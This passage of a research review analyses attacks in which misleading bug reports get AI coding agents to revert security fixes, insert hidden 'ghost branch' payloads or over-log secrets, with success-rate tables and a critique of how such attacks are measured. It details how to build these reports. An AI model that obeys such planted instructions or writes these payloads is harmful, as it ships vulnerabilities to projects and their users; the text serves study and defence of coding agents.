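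In 14 cases, the report asked the agent to undo a past security fix. The researchers took a public fix for a known vulnerability and had a model write a complaint about the fix in the style of an annoyed developer. One report complained that a check in Django was rejecting legitimate web pages and asked for its removal. SWE-agent removed the check, which Django had added to close a vulnerability.

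Such complaints are believable because security fixes often make software stricter, and some users do lose something they relied on. The attacker also has little to invent, because the old code and a description of its flaw are both public.

The other reports had different aims. The table shows how many achieved them and how many of the patches failed the project's tests by causing more failures than the project tolerates.

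| Aim of the report | Reports | Goal reached | Patches that failed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a past security fix | 14 | 13 | 7 |
| Insert chosen insecure code | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Leak secrets or run commands during testing | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Waste effort on useless changes | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Make the agent do an unrelated task | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 46 | 12 |

Of the 51 reports, 46 (90%) produced the patch the attacker wanted. But that figure includes patches that failed the tests, and 13 of the 51 reports were meant only to waste time or computing power. The published totals imply that 22 to 27 of the 38 reports aimed at security (58% to 71%) both reached their goal and got past the tests. Tests were most useful against reports that asked the agent to undo a fix, probably because developers often add a test along with a security fix. Only four of the 14 patches from these reports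 left the test results unchanged, and three more added failures that the project would have tolerated.

An experienced developer and a security specialist found the reports plausible at first glance but thought a careful reader could also have caught most of them. Requests to send secrets to an outside server were especially obvious, while the reversions were harder to spot.

Writing a report cost about $0.0003 on average, while running the agent on it cost $0.87. An attacker can therefore afford many failed attempts, and even those cost the project money.

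### A real fix with a hidden branch

Chen and colleagues set themselves a harder task. Their issues describe real bugs, and the patch has to fix the bug as well as add the payload. They express this as an optimisation problem, which extends the notation *p* = *A*(*C*, *I*) for an agent *A* that turns a codebase *C* and an issue *I* into a patch *p*. Writing *I*ₐ for the attacker's issue, the problem is

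*I*ₐ = arg max over *I′* of *L*( *E*(*C* ⊕ *p′*, *x*ₐ), *y*ₐ )

subject to *p′* = *A*(*C*, *I′*) and *E*(*C* ⊕ *p′*, *x*) = *y* for every test (*x*, *y*) in *T*.

Here *C* ⊕ *p′* is the project with the patch applied, and *E*(*C* ⊕ *p′*, *x*) is what the patched program does with the input *x*. The attacker chooses an input *x*ₐ and a harmful result *y*ₐ, and *L* measures how close the patched program comes to producing *y*ₐ on *x*ₐ. The attacker looks for the issue that maximizes *L* while the patched program still gives the expected output on every test in *T*.

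A program that does something harmful might fail a test. SWExploit avoids this with what Chen and colleagues call a ghost branch, a path through the new code that the program takes only when it receives an input the attacker has chosen. On all other inputs, the program behaves as the maintainers expect, so the tests pass as long as none of them uses the chosen input.

The method builds the misleading issue in three stages:

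1. **Finding a place for the payload.** SWExploit runs the program on the input from the original bug report and records which functions it calls. It keeps those that receive text, and a language model picks the most suitable one. This matters because code that the program never calls can do no harm.
2. **Writing the issue.** A language model invents technical evidence, such as an error message, which suggests that the program lacks the code the attacker wants. It blends this into the original report and leaves most of the real description in place.
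3. **Refining it.** The agent attempts the issue, and SWExploit checks whether the patch contains the payload and whether anything calls it. If not, a language model revises the issue and the agent tries again.

The third stage replaces *L* with a check that does not run the program, because the attacker cannot know which input will reach the payload in a patch the agent has not written yet. It does not check the tests either. The method relies on the original bug description remaining in the issue to meet the condition in the formula.

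Chen and colleagues tested SWExploit on SWE-bench Lite with three agents and five models. The main payload let an attacker run commands on the machine (CWE-78). They counted a patch as vulnerable if the static analyser Bandit flagged it and other code called the payload. The last column of the table shows the share of all attempts that produced a vulnerable patch that passed the tests, calculated by multiplying the two columns before it.

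| Agent | Model | Bugs fixed without attack | Bugs fixed under attack | Correct patches that were vulnerable | All attempts that were both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 17% | 75% | 13% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42% | 41% | 80% | 33% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% | 48% | 78% | 37% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 30% | 74% | 22% |
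| mini-SWE-agent | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11% | 11% | 91% | 10% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 16% | 82% | 13% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 32% | 82% | 26% |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 46% | 45% | 87% | 39% |
| SWE-agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 30% | 75% | 23% |
| SWE-agent | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 10% | 84% | 8% |
| ExpeRepair | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 38% | 71% | 27% |
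| ExpeRepair | Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 48% | 75% | 36% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that 71% to 91% of correct patches were vulnerable. This is the right figure for a project deciding how far to trust a patch that has passed its tests. An attacker cares more about the rates in the last column, which run from 8% to 39%. The 91% comes from a model that fixed only 11% of the bugs, so it is based on about 30 patches.

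Chen and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn, using mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They number the parts without naming them, but the parts presumably match the three stages. Without the first part, almost none of the patches counted as vulnerable, which makes sense if nothing called the payload. Without the second, the vulnerable share of correct patches fell from 80% to 35%, and the agent fixed only 25% of the bugs. Without the third, the vulnerable share fell to 63%, so an attacker who never sees the agent's patches would succeed less often but still have a strong attack.

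The attack's success also depends on which model writes the issue. With the same agent as the target, 39% of correct patches were vulnerable when Gemini 2.0 Flash helped to write the issues, and 94% when Claude Sonnet 4 did. Better models may make this attack more dangerous even if repair agents become no easier to mislead.

### One suggestion at the end of an issue

Peng and colleagues used a much simpler attack. They wrote one piece of insecure advice for each of four weaknesses, phrased it as a helpful suggestion from a developer, and added it to the end of real issues. They did not adapt the advice to the project or revise it after a failure.

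They tested 12 pairs, combining each of three agents (mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent and OpenHands) with each of four models. They tested each pair only on issues from SWE-bench Verified that it had already solved without the attack, which gave between 54 and 328 issues per pair. An attack succeeded if the patch passed the tests and a language model judged that it contained the intended weakness.

The highest success rate was 56.3%, for SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. The study also gives a figure of 62.9% for another pair, but that comes from a looser measure, which counts a patch that contains any of the four weaknesses, even if it is not the intended one. Almost all the success came from one weakness, CWE-538, in which a program puts sensitive information where the wrong people can read it:

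| Weakness | Lowest rate among the 12 pairs | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed information (CWE-538) | 15.0% | 56.3% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 0.0% | 27.4% |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 0.0% | 13.8% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 0.0% | 2.8% |

The advice for CWE-538 asked the agent to log more information to help with debugging. Peng and colleagues think agents complied because programmers often make such requests. Agents seem to have learned to avoid the coding patterns behind the other weaknesses. The logging payload is the easiest of the four to plant but probably the least certain to be useful to an attacker, because the harm from an extra log entry depends on what the program handles and who can read its logs.

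Attacks targeting six more weaknesses, tested on mini-SWE-agent with two open-weight models, succeeded between 0.4% and 7.7% of the time. Some of the vulnerable patches would have appeared without an attack. When the same agent worked from unaltered issues, the judge found one of the four main weaknesses in 4.3% to 6.0% of its correct patches, depending on the model.

The attack worked better on easy bugs. Patches that took the agent fewer steps were more likely to be vulnerable. Peng and colleagues had expected the opposite, because longer sessions would give the agent more chances to go wrong. They suggest that a difficult bug leaves the agent less freedom in how it writes the patch.

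### Whether the attack contaminates the agent's internal state

Peng and colleagues also tried to find out how the hostile advice affects the patch. It might send the agent to the wrong files or distort its reasoning along the way. They recorded an agent solving the original issue and stopped just before it edited any code. They then added the advice to the issue at the start of the record, left all the later steps unchanged, and let the model write the patch.

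The attack still worked. With Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the success rate for CWE-538 was 47.5%, compared with 54.2% in an ordinary attack. With Qwen3-Coder, the rate rose from 19.0% to 25.0%. So the attack does not depend on misdirecting the agent's search, and someone who watched only the steps before the edit might see nothing wrong.

Peng and colleagues go further and say that the hostile text contaminates the model's internal state, specifically the key-value cache, where a model stores the results of processing earlier text to avoid repeating the work. In their view, the contamination happens when the model first reads the issue and persists until it writes the patch.

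The experiment does not support that explanation over a simpler one. The hostile advice was still in the issue when the model wrote the patch, so the model could have followed it like any other instruction in its context. A model uses its cache to refer back to earlier text, so saying that the cache carried the advice adds little to saying that the model had read it.

A better test would delete the advice from the context just before the edit but keep the steps the agent took while the advice was there. If the patch were still vulnerable, the influence must have passed into something else, such as the agent's notes or the stored results for text that came after the advice. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they observed only the agent's behaviour, not its internal representations.

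If the model is just following advice that it can still see, a project should be able to help by removing that advice, even late in the session. Removing it after the agent had read it might not help if the cause were hidden contamination.

### Issues written without knowing the agent

Trad and colleagues built the largest test, a benchmark called SWEADV with 750 misleading issues. They took 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and wrote five versions of each, with payloads for running commands, rebuilding objects from untrusted data, writing files to the wrong place, making the program hang, and protecting sensitive data with a weak hash.

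Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the issues and acted as a practice agent. Trad and colleagues kept an issue once the practice agent's patch contained the payload and called it, whether or not the patch passed the tests. They then gave the finished issues to mini-SWE-agent with three other models, one attempt each, and counted an attack as successful if the patch passed the tests and contained a working connection to the payload.

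| Model | Bugs fixed, original issue | Bugs fixed, misleading issue | Payload added and called | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 55.3% | 63.5% | 81.7% | 52.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R | 67.3% | 64.1% | 76.3% | 48.5% |

Adding the payload seems to have had almost no effect on whether the agent fixed the bug. If the two were unrelated, the values in the last column would be 51.9%, 54.8% and 48.9%, which are very close to the actual results. GPT-5-Mini even fixed more bugs with the misleading issues. Trad and colleagues suggest that the added text gave the model more detailed instructions for writing the code.

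Some payloads are easier to insert into a repair than others. The weak hash succeeded on 64.0% of tasks with MiniMax-M2.5, the highest rate for any payload and model. Writing files to the wrong place succeeded on only 44.7% with the same model and 40.0% with DeepSeek-R, possibly because changing how a program handles files is more likely to break its tests.

The benchmark gives the attacker an advantage that an outsider would not have. Trad and colleagues targeted the payload at the function that the human fix for each bug had changed most. The model that wrote the issue never saw the fix, but its instructions named that function. A real attacker would have no fix to consult while the bug was still open, and would have to guess which function the agent will edit.

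The payloads also take their harmful input from environment variables, which are settings on the machine that runs the program. A website visitor normally cannot change these settings, so the attacker would need some other form of access before they could exploit most of these vulnerabilities.

### Why SWExploit did worse when others reran it

Trad and colleagues also tried SWExploit's issues on their three models. The attack succeeded in 18.8% of attempts with GPT-5-Mini, 23.2% with MiniMax-M2.5 and 26.4% with DeepSeek-R. They conclude that SWEADV is the stronger test. Two researchers worked on both studies, so the low figures are unlikely to come from a misunderstanding of the method, but several things had changed between the studies.

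The difference in how the studies report success explains very little of the gap between their results. SWExploit's 71% to 91% is a share of correct patches, while the rerun gives a share of all attempts. But the models fixed about 95% of the bugs in the rerun, and every patch that contained a payload also passed the tests, so the rerun's rates would still be only about 20% to 28% as a share of correct patches.

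Most of the issues in the rerun were also different. Chen and colleagues had released their misleading issues only for the command-running payload, so Trad and colleagues had to reconstruct the issues for the other four by putting new instructions into the same framework. Four-fifths of the rerun therefore used text that SWExploit had never produced or refined, and that text may have been less persuasive.

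Finally, SWExploit tuned its issues on Claude and Gemini models, and the rerun used neither. Chen and colleagues report that issues written for one model often work about as well on another, but they tested this only among the models in their own study. The lack of tuning for the rerun's models probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results, since SWExploit without its refinement stage still made 63% of correct patches vulnerable on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two studies also used different checks to decide whether a patch was vulnerable.

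The rerun is therefore weak evidence that SWExploit was overrated, but it suggests that the original success rates may not carry over to another model and payload unless the attacker does more work.

### Whether better models are easier to mislead

Peng et al. and Trad et al. both suggest that more capable models may be easier to mislead because they follow instructions better, but the evidence for this is weak. The idea is plausible, since a model that ignores parts of an issue will also ignore some of the attacker's requests. But a more capable model might also be better at recognising unsafe requests.

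Peng and colleagues rely on average success rates, which were highest for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini. The table breaks these averages down using the published results for the three agents.

| Model | Exposed information | Other three weaknesses | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.7% | 0.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.4% | 5.4% | 13.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 29.2% | 4.3% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 25.0% | 2.7% | 8.3% |

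Claude Sonnet 4 was the easiest model to mislead into logging too much, but the hardest to mislead into anything else. It seems to recognise well-known dangerous code but not the risk of extra logging, which fits these results better than general obedience does. The models at the top of the table also may not have been the most capable. On mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 46% of the sampled issues before any attack and Kimi K2 solved 60%, although an unstable test environment caused some of the failures.

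Trad and colleagues base their suggestion on Claude Opus 4.5, which produced a test-passing vulnerable patch for 85.4% of the issues they gave it. To save money, they tested it only on the 206 issues that had already misled all three other models, so its rate can't be compared directly with their 48.5% to 54.0%.

Opus 4.5, a strong model of its time, was misled by 176 of those 206 issues, including some that nobody had tuned for it. This does not show whether it was easier or harder to mislead than the other models. The attack's success rate against them was 100% on these issues by definition, but they might have avoided some of the same mistakes on a second attempt. On the full benchmark, the rate for Opus 4.5 could have been anywhere from 23%, if it had resisted all the other 544 issues, to 96%, if it had been misled by every one.

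The attack can still succeed more often with a more capable model, because a vulnerable patch must fix the bug to pass the tests. In the SWExploit study, mini-SWE-agent added a working payload to 78% of its patches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 79% with Claude Sonnet 4. The newer model was no easier to mislead, but it fixed 48% of the bugs instead of 17%, so the share of attempts producing a vulnerable patch that passed the tests rose from 13% to 37%. As agents come to fix nearly every bug, failed fixes will stop limiting the attack, and it will succeed more often unless models also get better at refusing the payload.

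The best comparison of newer models comes from a related attack, in which an insider gives a coding agent three work requests that each look harmless but together create a vulnerability. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested 199 such sequences and attacked each finished program to check that the vulnerability was real. The attack succeeded on 85.9% of sequences with GPT-5.3 and 61.8% with the later GPT-5.4. The rates were 58.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 53.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, the lowest of the nine models. Steinberg and Gal found that the ranking did not follow release date or size.

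These results are evidence against a simple rule that better models are easier to mislead. They do not settle the question for bug reports, where the agent has to detect a different problem. An agent in MOSAIC-Bench has to notice that several individually harmless changes are dangerous together, whereas the bug-report studies put the insecure code in a single request, and the agent has to notice that this code is unsafe or unrelated to the bug.

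The form of the request clearly affects how current models respond. When Steinberg and Gal asked for the same vulnerabilities openly in one request, the two Claude models produced them at most 1.9% of the time, mostly because they refused. The two GPT models produced them 9.3% to 20.4% of the time and usually wrote a safer version instead. In all the runs with separate requests, the nine models refused only twice.

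*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested malicious issues on commercial agents that can use a developer's files and tools. According to an article about the study, 66.5% of the issues got past every safeguard across Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code, and the rate for Codex Desktop alone was 79.2%. The study covers harms such as stolen data and compromised machines as well as insecure code, so its rates are not comparable with those for vulnerable patches that pass tests.

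Claude Opus 4.5 is the newest Claude model that the four bug-report studies tested as a repair agent, and it was tested only on the preselected issues. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that hostile project files had no clear effect on the security of its code. But those files set general rules for a project, and an agent may give more weight to a requirement in the bug report it has been told to resolve.

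## What counts as a successful attack

For tests of language models in general, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write the attack success rate as

success rate = (1/*N*) Σ *c*( *f*(*x*ᵢ), *y* )

where *x*ᵢ is one of *N* test inputs and *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's output. The judge *c* returns 1 if the output shows the behaviour *y* that the attacker wants, and 0 if it does not. A judge can be a program, a person or another language model. Mazeika and colleagues found that a single setting, the length of the model's answers, could change the rate by up to 30%. Earlier papers had not agreed on that setting, so their rates were hardly comparable. Studies of insecure code also differ in what the judge looks for and in which attempts belong in *N*.

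### From a flagged weakness to a working one

Under the loosest criterion, an attack succeeds if a judge finds any weakness in the code. Stricter studies require the type of weakness the attacker chose, or the exact payload. A payload does no harm unless the rest of the program calls it, so some researchers check for that call. The most direct evidence comes from running the program on an input that triggers the payload.

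| Requirement | Studies, with the judge in brackets |
|---|---|
| The code has some weakness | RedCoder (static analyser); Munir and colleagues (five detectors); the poisoned search tool (language model) |
| The code has the chosen type of weakness | INSEC (CodeQL); Cotroneo and colleagues (human readers); Peng and colleagues (language model) |
| The code contains the exact payload | Schuster and colleagues, TrojanPuzzle, Lee and colleagues, Hu and colleagues (comparison with the attacker's text) |
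| The rest of the program calls the payload | SWExploit (Bandit and a check for calls); SWEADV (rules for each payload, backed by a trial run) |
| The harm occurs when the code runs | RedCodeAgent, Kerkoporta, MOSAIC-Bench, *Usability as a Weapon*, Santos de Moura and colleagues, SWExploit's second measure (running the code) |

An attack can meet the requirement in one row without meeting all the earlier ones. In *Usability as a Weapon*, for example, the program has to fail a security check, but the flaw can take any form, so an attack can meet the last requirement without the third. The bug reports that Przymus and colleagues wrote, and two experts judged, do not fit the table at all because some aimed only to waste effort.

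Researchers can add to any row the separate requirement that the code pass the project's tests. Peng and colleagues add it to the second row and Trad and colleagues to the fourth. This requirement matters because a patch that contains the payload but breaks the project will probably never reach users. It also matters when researchers measure security without an attacker because, as Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, a program that does nothing passes every security test.

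Loosening the criterion by one row can noticeably change a result. The best attack on GPT-5 mini in SWE-agent succeeded on 50.0% of issues when Peng and colleagues required the weakness the attacker had chosen, and on 62.9% under their looser measure.

### Errors that judges make

Static analysers work well when the weakness matches one of their rules, as it did for CodeQL in the INSEC study. But on SWEADV, Bandit flagged only 10.4% to 13.2% of the patches that Trad and colleagues count as successful attacks. If they had also required a Bandit warning, as Chen and colleagues do for SWExploit, their success rates would have fallen from 48.5–54.0% to 5–7%.

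Comparing code with the attacker's text produces few false alarms, but it misses the same flaw when it is written differently. Tests that search the code's text for signs of safety are easier to fool. Wu and colleagues found that a program could sometimes pass an existing security test just by including certain comments, so they wrote new tests that attack the running program. To check each new test, they pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments, and they accepted the test only if this code still failed it.

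A language model can detect flaws that no rule describes, but its verdicts need checking. Peng and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder as the judge and report no comparison with human reviewers. Qwen3-Coder is also one of the four models they tested, and language models sometimes rate their own output too favourably, which could make its patches look safer than they are. The results show no obvious sign of this. Attacks on Qwen3-Coder had the lowest average success rate, but with mini-SWE-agent its patches had the highest rate of vulnerabilities on unaltered issues.

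Running the code gives the fewest false alarms. It also misses every flaw that the chosen inputs fail to reach.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how such errors distort a success rate. Let α be the true rate. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate is then, on average,

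TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one example, an attack truly succeeds half the time against each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. This implies that the judge counts 16% of failed attacks as successes on one system and 30% on the other. Researchers who compare models therefore need to know how often the judge makes each kind of error on each model, not just its overall accuracy.

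False alarms distort low success rates most. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of vulnerable patches and wrongly flags 4% of sound ones. A true success rate of 50% would be measured as 47%, but a true rate of 1% would be measured as almost 5%. Errors of this kind could account for all of the SQL injection successes that Peng and colleagues report in their main results, where the rate is at most 2.8%, but not for their 56.3% rate for exposed information.

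### Insecure code without an attack

Models also write vulnerable code when nobody is attacking them. An attack should get credit only for the excess:

excess = Pr(vulnerable | attack) − Pr(vulnerable | same tasks, no attack)

For INSEC on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the excess is 73% − 22%, or 51 percentage points.

On unaltered issues, Peng and colleagues' judge found a weakness in 4.3% to 6.0% of mini-SWE-agent's correct patches, depending on the model, and in 0% to 4.1% of the other two agents' correct patches. The table compares mini-SWE-agent's correct patches with and without the attack.

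| Weakness | Kimi K2, no attack | Kimi K2, attack | GPT-5 mini, no attack | GPT-5 mini, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed information | 2.7% | 50.9% | 1.8% | 32.5% |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.7% | 8.4% | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| Code injection | 1.7% | 17.2% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| SQL injection | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

The attack clearly caused most of the information exposure. It did almost nothing to make GPT-5 mini write code injection vulnerabilities, and that model's SQL injection figures represent two patches without the attack and one with it.

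The baseline can account for much of a moderate success rate. In a smaller sample, the information-exposure attack succeeded on 19.0% of issues with Qwen3-Coder, but the judge found the same weakness in 9.5% of the model's patches for the unaltered issues, so half of the apparent success did not depend on the attack. In the main sample, the rates were 15.0% and 5.6%, which is nearly the same difference.

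Newer studies find much higher baseline rates of vulnerable code on tasks that involve security. Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and gave them to six agents running models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In each task, the agent must write a function, a file or a larger part of a project in which the original developers once introduced a vulnerability. The instructions describe what the program should do but never mention security. Depending on the model, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the programs worked, but the best model, Fable 5, produced a program that was both working and secure on only 25.1% of tasks. For every model, about two thirds or more of the working programs failed the security tests. An earlier benchmark, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), found exploitable flaws in over 70% of working programs.

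These rates are more than ten times those Peng and colleagues found, and the choice of tasks probably explains most of the difference. Every task in the newer benchmark offers a chance to repeat a known vulnerability, whereas most bugs in SWE-bench have little to do with security. The older study's judge also checked for only four types of weakness.

The surrounding code also affects the baseline. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested current agents on real C and C++ projects. The share of secure programs was on average 35.4% lower when similar code already in the project was insecure than when it was secure. A fair baseline therefore needs the same task in the same project, with only the attacker's text removed.

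The excess can understate an attack's danger. If three quarters of an agent's programs are vulnerable without an attack, an attack can add at most 25 percentage points. But the attacker also knows which flaw they asked for and roughly where to look for it, an advantage the excess doesn't measure.

If an attack counts as successful only when the model writes the exact payload, the baseline success rate is usually close to zero, since few models would write an attacker's made-up function by chance. But some payloads are ordinary code. In the TrojanPuzzle experiments, the model sometimes suggested the CWE-22 payload before any poisoning.

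### Several suggestions for each prompt

Aghakhani and colleagues use the name attack@*k* for the share of prompts on which at least one of the first *k* suggestions contains the payload. If every suggestion has the same chance *p* of containing it, and the suggestions are independent, then

attack@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 5% chance for each suggestion, the attack succeeds on 40% of prompts in ten suggestions and 92% in fifty.

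Actual success rates rise more slowly with the number of suggestions, because some prompts trigger the payload more often than others. Suppose the payload appears in half of the suggestions for one prompt in ten, and never for the others. The average chance per suggestion is still 5%, but at least one of ten suggestions contains the payload for only about 10% of prompts.

The TrojanPuzzle data look more like this uneven case. The unpoisoned model produced the CWE-22 payload for 2.5% of prompts with one suggestion. From that rate, the formula predicts 22% with ten suggestions and 72% with fifty, but the measured rate was 12.5% for both. Plain poisoning succeeded on 41.88% of prompts with ten suggestions. The formula then predicts 93% with fifty, but the measured rate was 56.88%. The comparison is inexact because each rate is the best of three settings for the randomness of the output, but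 the gaps are too large for that to matter much. Researchers can't reliably convert a rate for ten suggestions into a rate for one, so they need to measure both.

Repeated tries can also make one attack look better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported an 89% success rate for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new jailbreak's result could be picked from 392 answers to each request, while the older one's came from a single answer. With 392 answers, even a 1% chance of success per answer would produce at least one success 98% of the time.

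They also sent plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and high randomness. The model complied at least once for 83% of the requests. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. An attack that gets many tries should therefore have to outperform repeating the plain request. The same caution applies to Hu and colleagues' count of prompts that succeeded at least once in 32 answers.

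### Correct patches and all attempts

A success rate for an attack on a repair agent can cover all attempts or only the correct patches. The two rates are related by

Pr(correct and vulnerable) = Pr(correct) × Pr(vulnerable | correct)

where "correct" means that the patch passes all the tests. The last term is a conditional rate, since it leaves out every patch that failed.

Peng and colleagues tested the attack for exposed information on 71 issues, using Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent. They report that 91.5% of the patches passed (65 of 71) and that 61.5% of those were vulnerable (40 of 65). So 56.3% of the attacked issues (40 of 71) produced a patch that passed and was vulnerable.

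The highest attack success rate in SWExploit's main results is 91%, but this is the share of correct patches that were vulnerable, and the model fixed only 11% of the bugs. About one attempt in ten (0.11 × 0.91 ≈ 0.10) therefore produced a patch that was both correct and vulnerable.

The success rate also depends on which issues are tested. In the SWE-agent example, Peng and colleagues started with a sample of 100 issues and kept only the 71 that the agent had already solved without an attack, so that the difficulty of the bugs would not affect the result. An attacker cannot be sure in advance which bugs an agent will solve. If the attack would have failed on all 29 excluded issues, its success rate on the whole sample would be 40%. The table applies this calculation to Claude Sonnet 4, the only model in both studies.

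| Share of | Exposed information, mini-SWE-agent | SWExploit, mini-SWE-agent | Exposed information, SWE-agent | SWExploit, SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 67.6% | 78% | 61.5% | 87% |
| Attacked issues | 52.2% | 37% | 56.3% | 39% |
| All sampled issues | 24% | 37% | 40% | 39% |

SWExploit looks stronger when success is measured as a share of correct patches, but weaker when it is measured as a share of attacked issues. As a share of the whole sample, its success rate is higher with one agent and level with the other. The studies used different bugs, payloads and judges, so we can't tell even from the last row which attack is better. The 24% and 40% may also be slightly low, since the agent might have solved some of the excluded issues on a second attempt.

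In Trad and colleagues' results, fixing the bug and adding the payload were nearly independent. For MiniMax-M2.5, multiplying the two rates gives 0.729 × 0.752 = 54.8%, and the observed rate of doing both was 54.0%.

Near-independence means that passing the tests reveals almost nothing about whether the payload is there. The published rates imply the following:

| Model | Patches with the payload, among those that passed | Patches with the payload, among those that failed |
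|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 83% | 80% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 74% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R | 76% | 77% |

If a project checked patches only by running its tests, it would discard failed repairs, but the proportion of vulnerable patches among the rest would stay about the same. This result depends on the payloads, which added behaviour that the tests did not cover. By contrast, when Przymus and colleagues asked an agent to undo past security fixes, half of the patches failed the tests.

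### Payloads that nobody managed to set off

An attack can fail even when the payload is present and the program calls it. To test whether attacks worked, Chen and colleagues wrote inputs by hand that were meant to trigger the payload and run a harmless command that created a folder. The table gives the results for mini-SWE-agent. Its last column multiplies the share of attempts that produced a correct patch by the share of those patches in which an input worked.

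| Model | Flagged by Bandit and called | An input set it off | An input set it off, among correct patches | Correct and set off, among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 42% | 33% | 6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 13% | 10% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 49% | 53% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 44% | 46% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73% | 54% | 73% | 8% |

All five models look about equally vulnerable under the looser measure, but the attack success rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls from 77% to 13% under the stricter one. Across all 12 pairs of agent and model, 4% to 25% of attempts produced a correct patch with a payload that an input triggered, while 8% to 39% produced a correct patch that Bandit flagged.

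Chen and colleagues call the stricter rate a lower bound. An agent may write the surrounding code in many ways, so nobody can list every input that might reach the payload, and a patch that passed the tests with the prepared inputs may still be vulnerable to another. The true rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet could be well above 13%. The study does not explain why this model did so much worse than the others. In SWE-agent, the same model reached 37%.

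SWExploit's method of revising issues may widen the gap. It keeps changing an issue until the payload is present and other code calls it, nearly the same condition the main success rate measures. Mazeika and colleagues warn that evaluating a method on the measure it optimises can inflate its results. SWExploit did not run the program when revising issues, so the exploitability tests are a more independent check.

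In the main results of the SWExploit study, Gemini 2.5 Pro has an exploitability rate of 44%, and 74% of its correct patches are vulnerable. An appendix reverses these two numbers, probably because two columns were swapped.

A payload that works in a laboratory may still produce a weakness that attackers can't reach. Peng and colleagues print one session in full, in which the agent is asked to change the default permissions for uploaded files and to follow advice that invites cross-site scripting. The agent makes the fix and notes that the advice seems unrelated. It then looks for somewhere to apply the advice and puts the unsafe web output in a file that the project uses only for its own tests, so visitors to a real website would never reach it.

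### Why the same attack scores 56% in one study and 8% in another

Chen and colleagues compared SWExploit with an adapted version of Peng and colleagues' attack. The adapted attack made at most 8% of all patches vulnerable, and at most 20% of the correct ones. In the original study, the same kind of attack reached 56.3%.

Most of the difference probably comes from the payload. The 56.3% is for advice to log more information, while the main comparison in the SWExploit study concerns code that runs commands, a weakness that the original study's advice did not cover. Claude Sonnet 4 readily logged too much, but advice to introduce one of the other three weaknesses in the original study worked on an average of only 0.5% of issues with that model. Chen and colleagues found rates of 0% to 1% for the same model. The two studies' results are therefore similar for payloads that agents recognise as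 dangerous.

The studies also judge success differently. Chen and colleagues explain that the older attacks often produce a dangerous function that nothing else in the program calls, and they rightly count such code as harmless. Checking whether anything calls the payload makes sense when it is a separate function, but an extra log entry inside an existing function runs whenever that function does. Bandit may also not flag an ordinary log entry. A patch that exposed passwords could therefore have counted as a success in one study and a failure in the other.

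The choice of issues explains a smaller part of the difference. Chen and colleagues attacked bugs whether or not the agent could normally fix them. Excluding the unsolved issues raised the other study's best rate from 40% to at most 56.3%.

The low figures are thus reasonable evidence that a single piece of advice rarely gets an agent to add and call a command-running function. They are weak evidence of how well the attack would work with a more innocent-looking request. The comparison also gives SWExploit an advantage, because it could revise each issue up to ten times, while the older attack was designed for a single attempt.

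The rates for another method in the comparison, an adapted RedCodeAgent, probably contain an error. They are identical for mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent with each of the five models, although the two agents fixed different shares of the bugs. With Claude Sonnet 4 in mini-SWE-agent, 8% of the correct patches reportedly contain a vulnerability, but 0% of all patches do. Since 21% of the patches were correct, the overall rate should be at least 1.5%, even allowing for rounding.

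## Whether checks on bug reports and patches catch the attack

A project can screen issues before the agent starts, warn the agent while it works, and check the patch afterwards. Researchers have tested all three defences against misleading bug reports. A useful check has to catch most hostile cases and leave nearly all harmless ones alone. Many studies combine these two success rates into a single accuracy figure, which depends heavily on the share of test cases that are hostile.

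### Filters that read the issue

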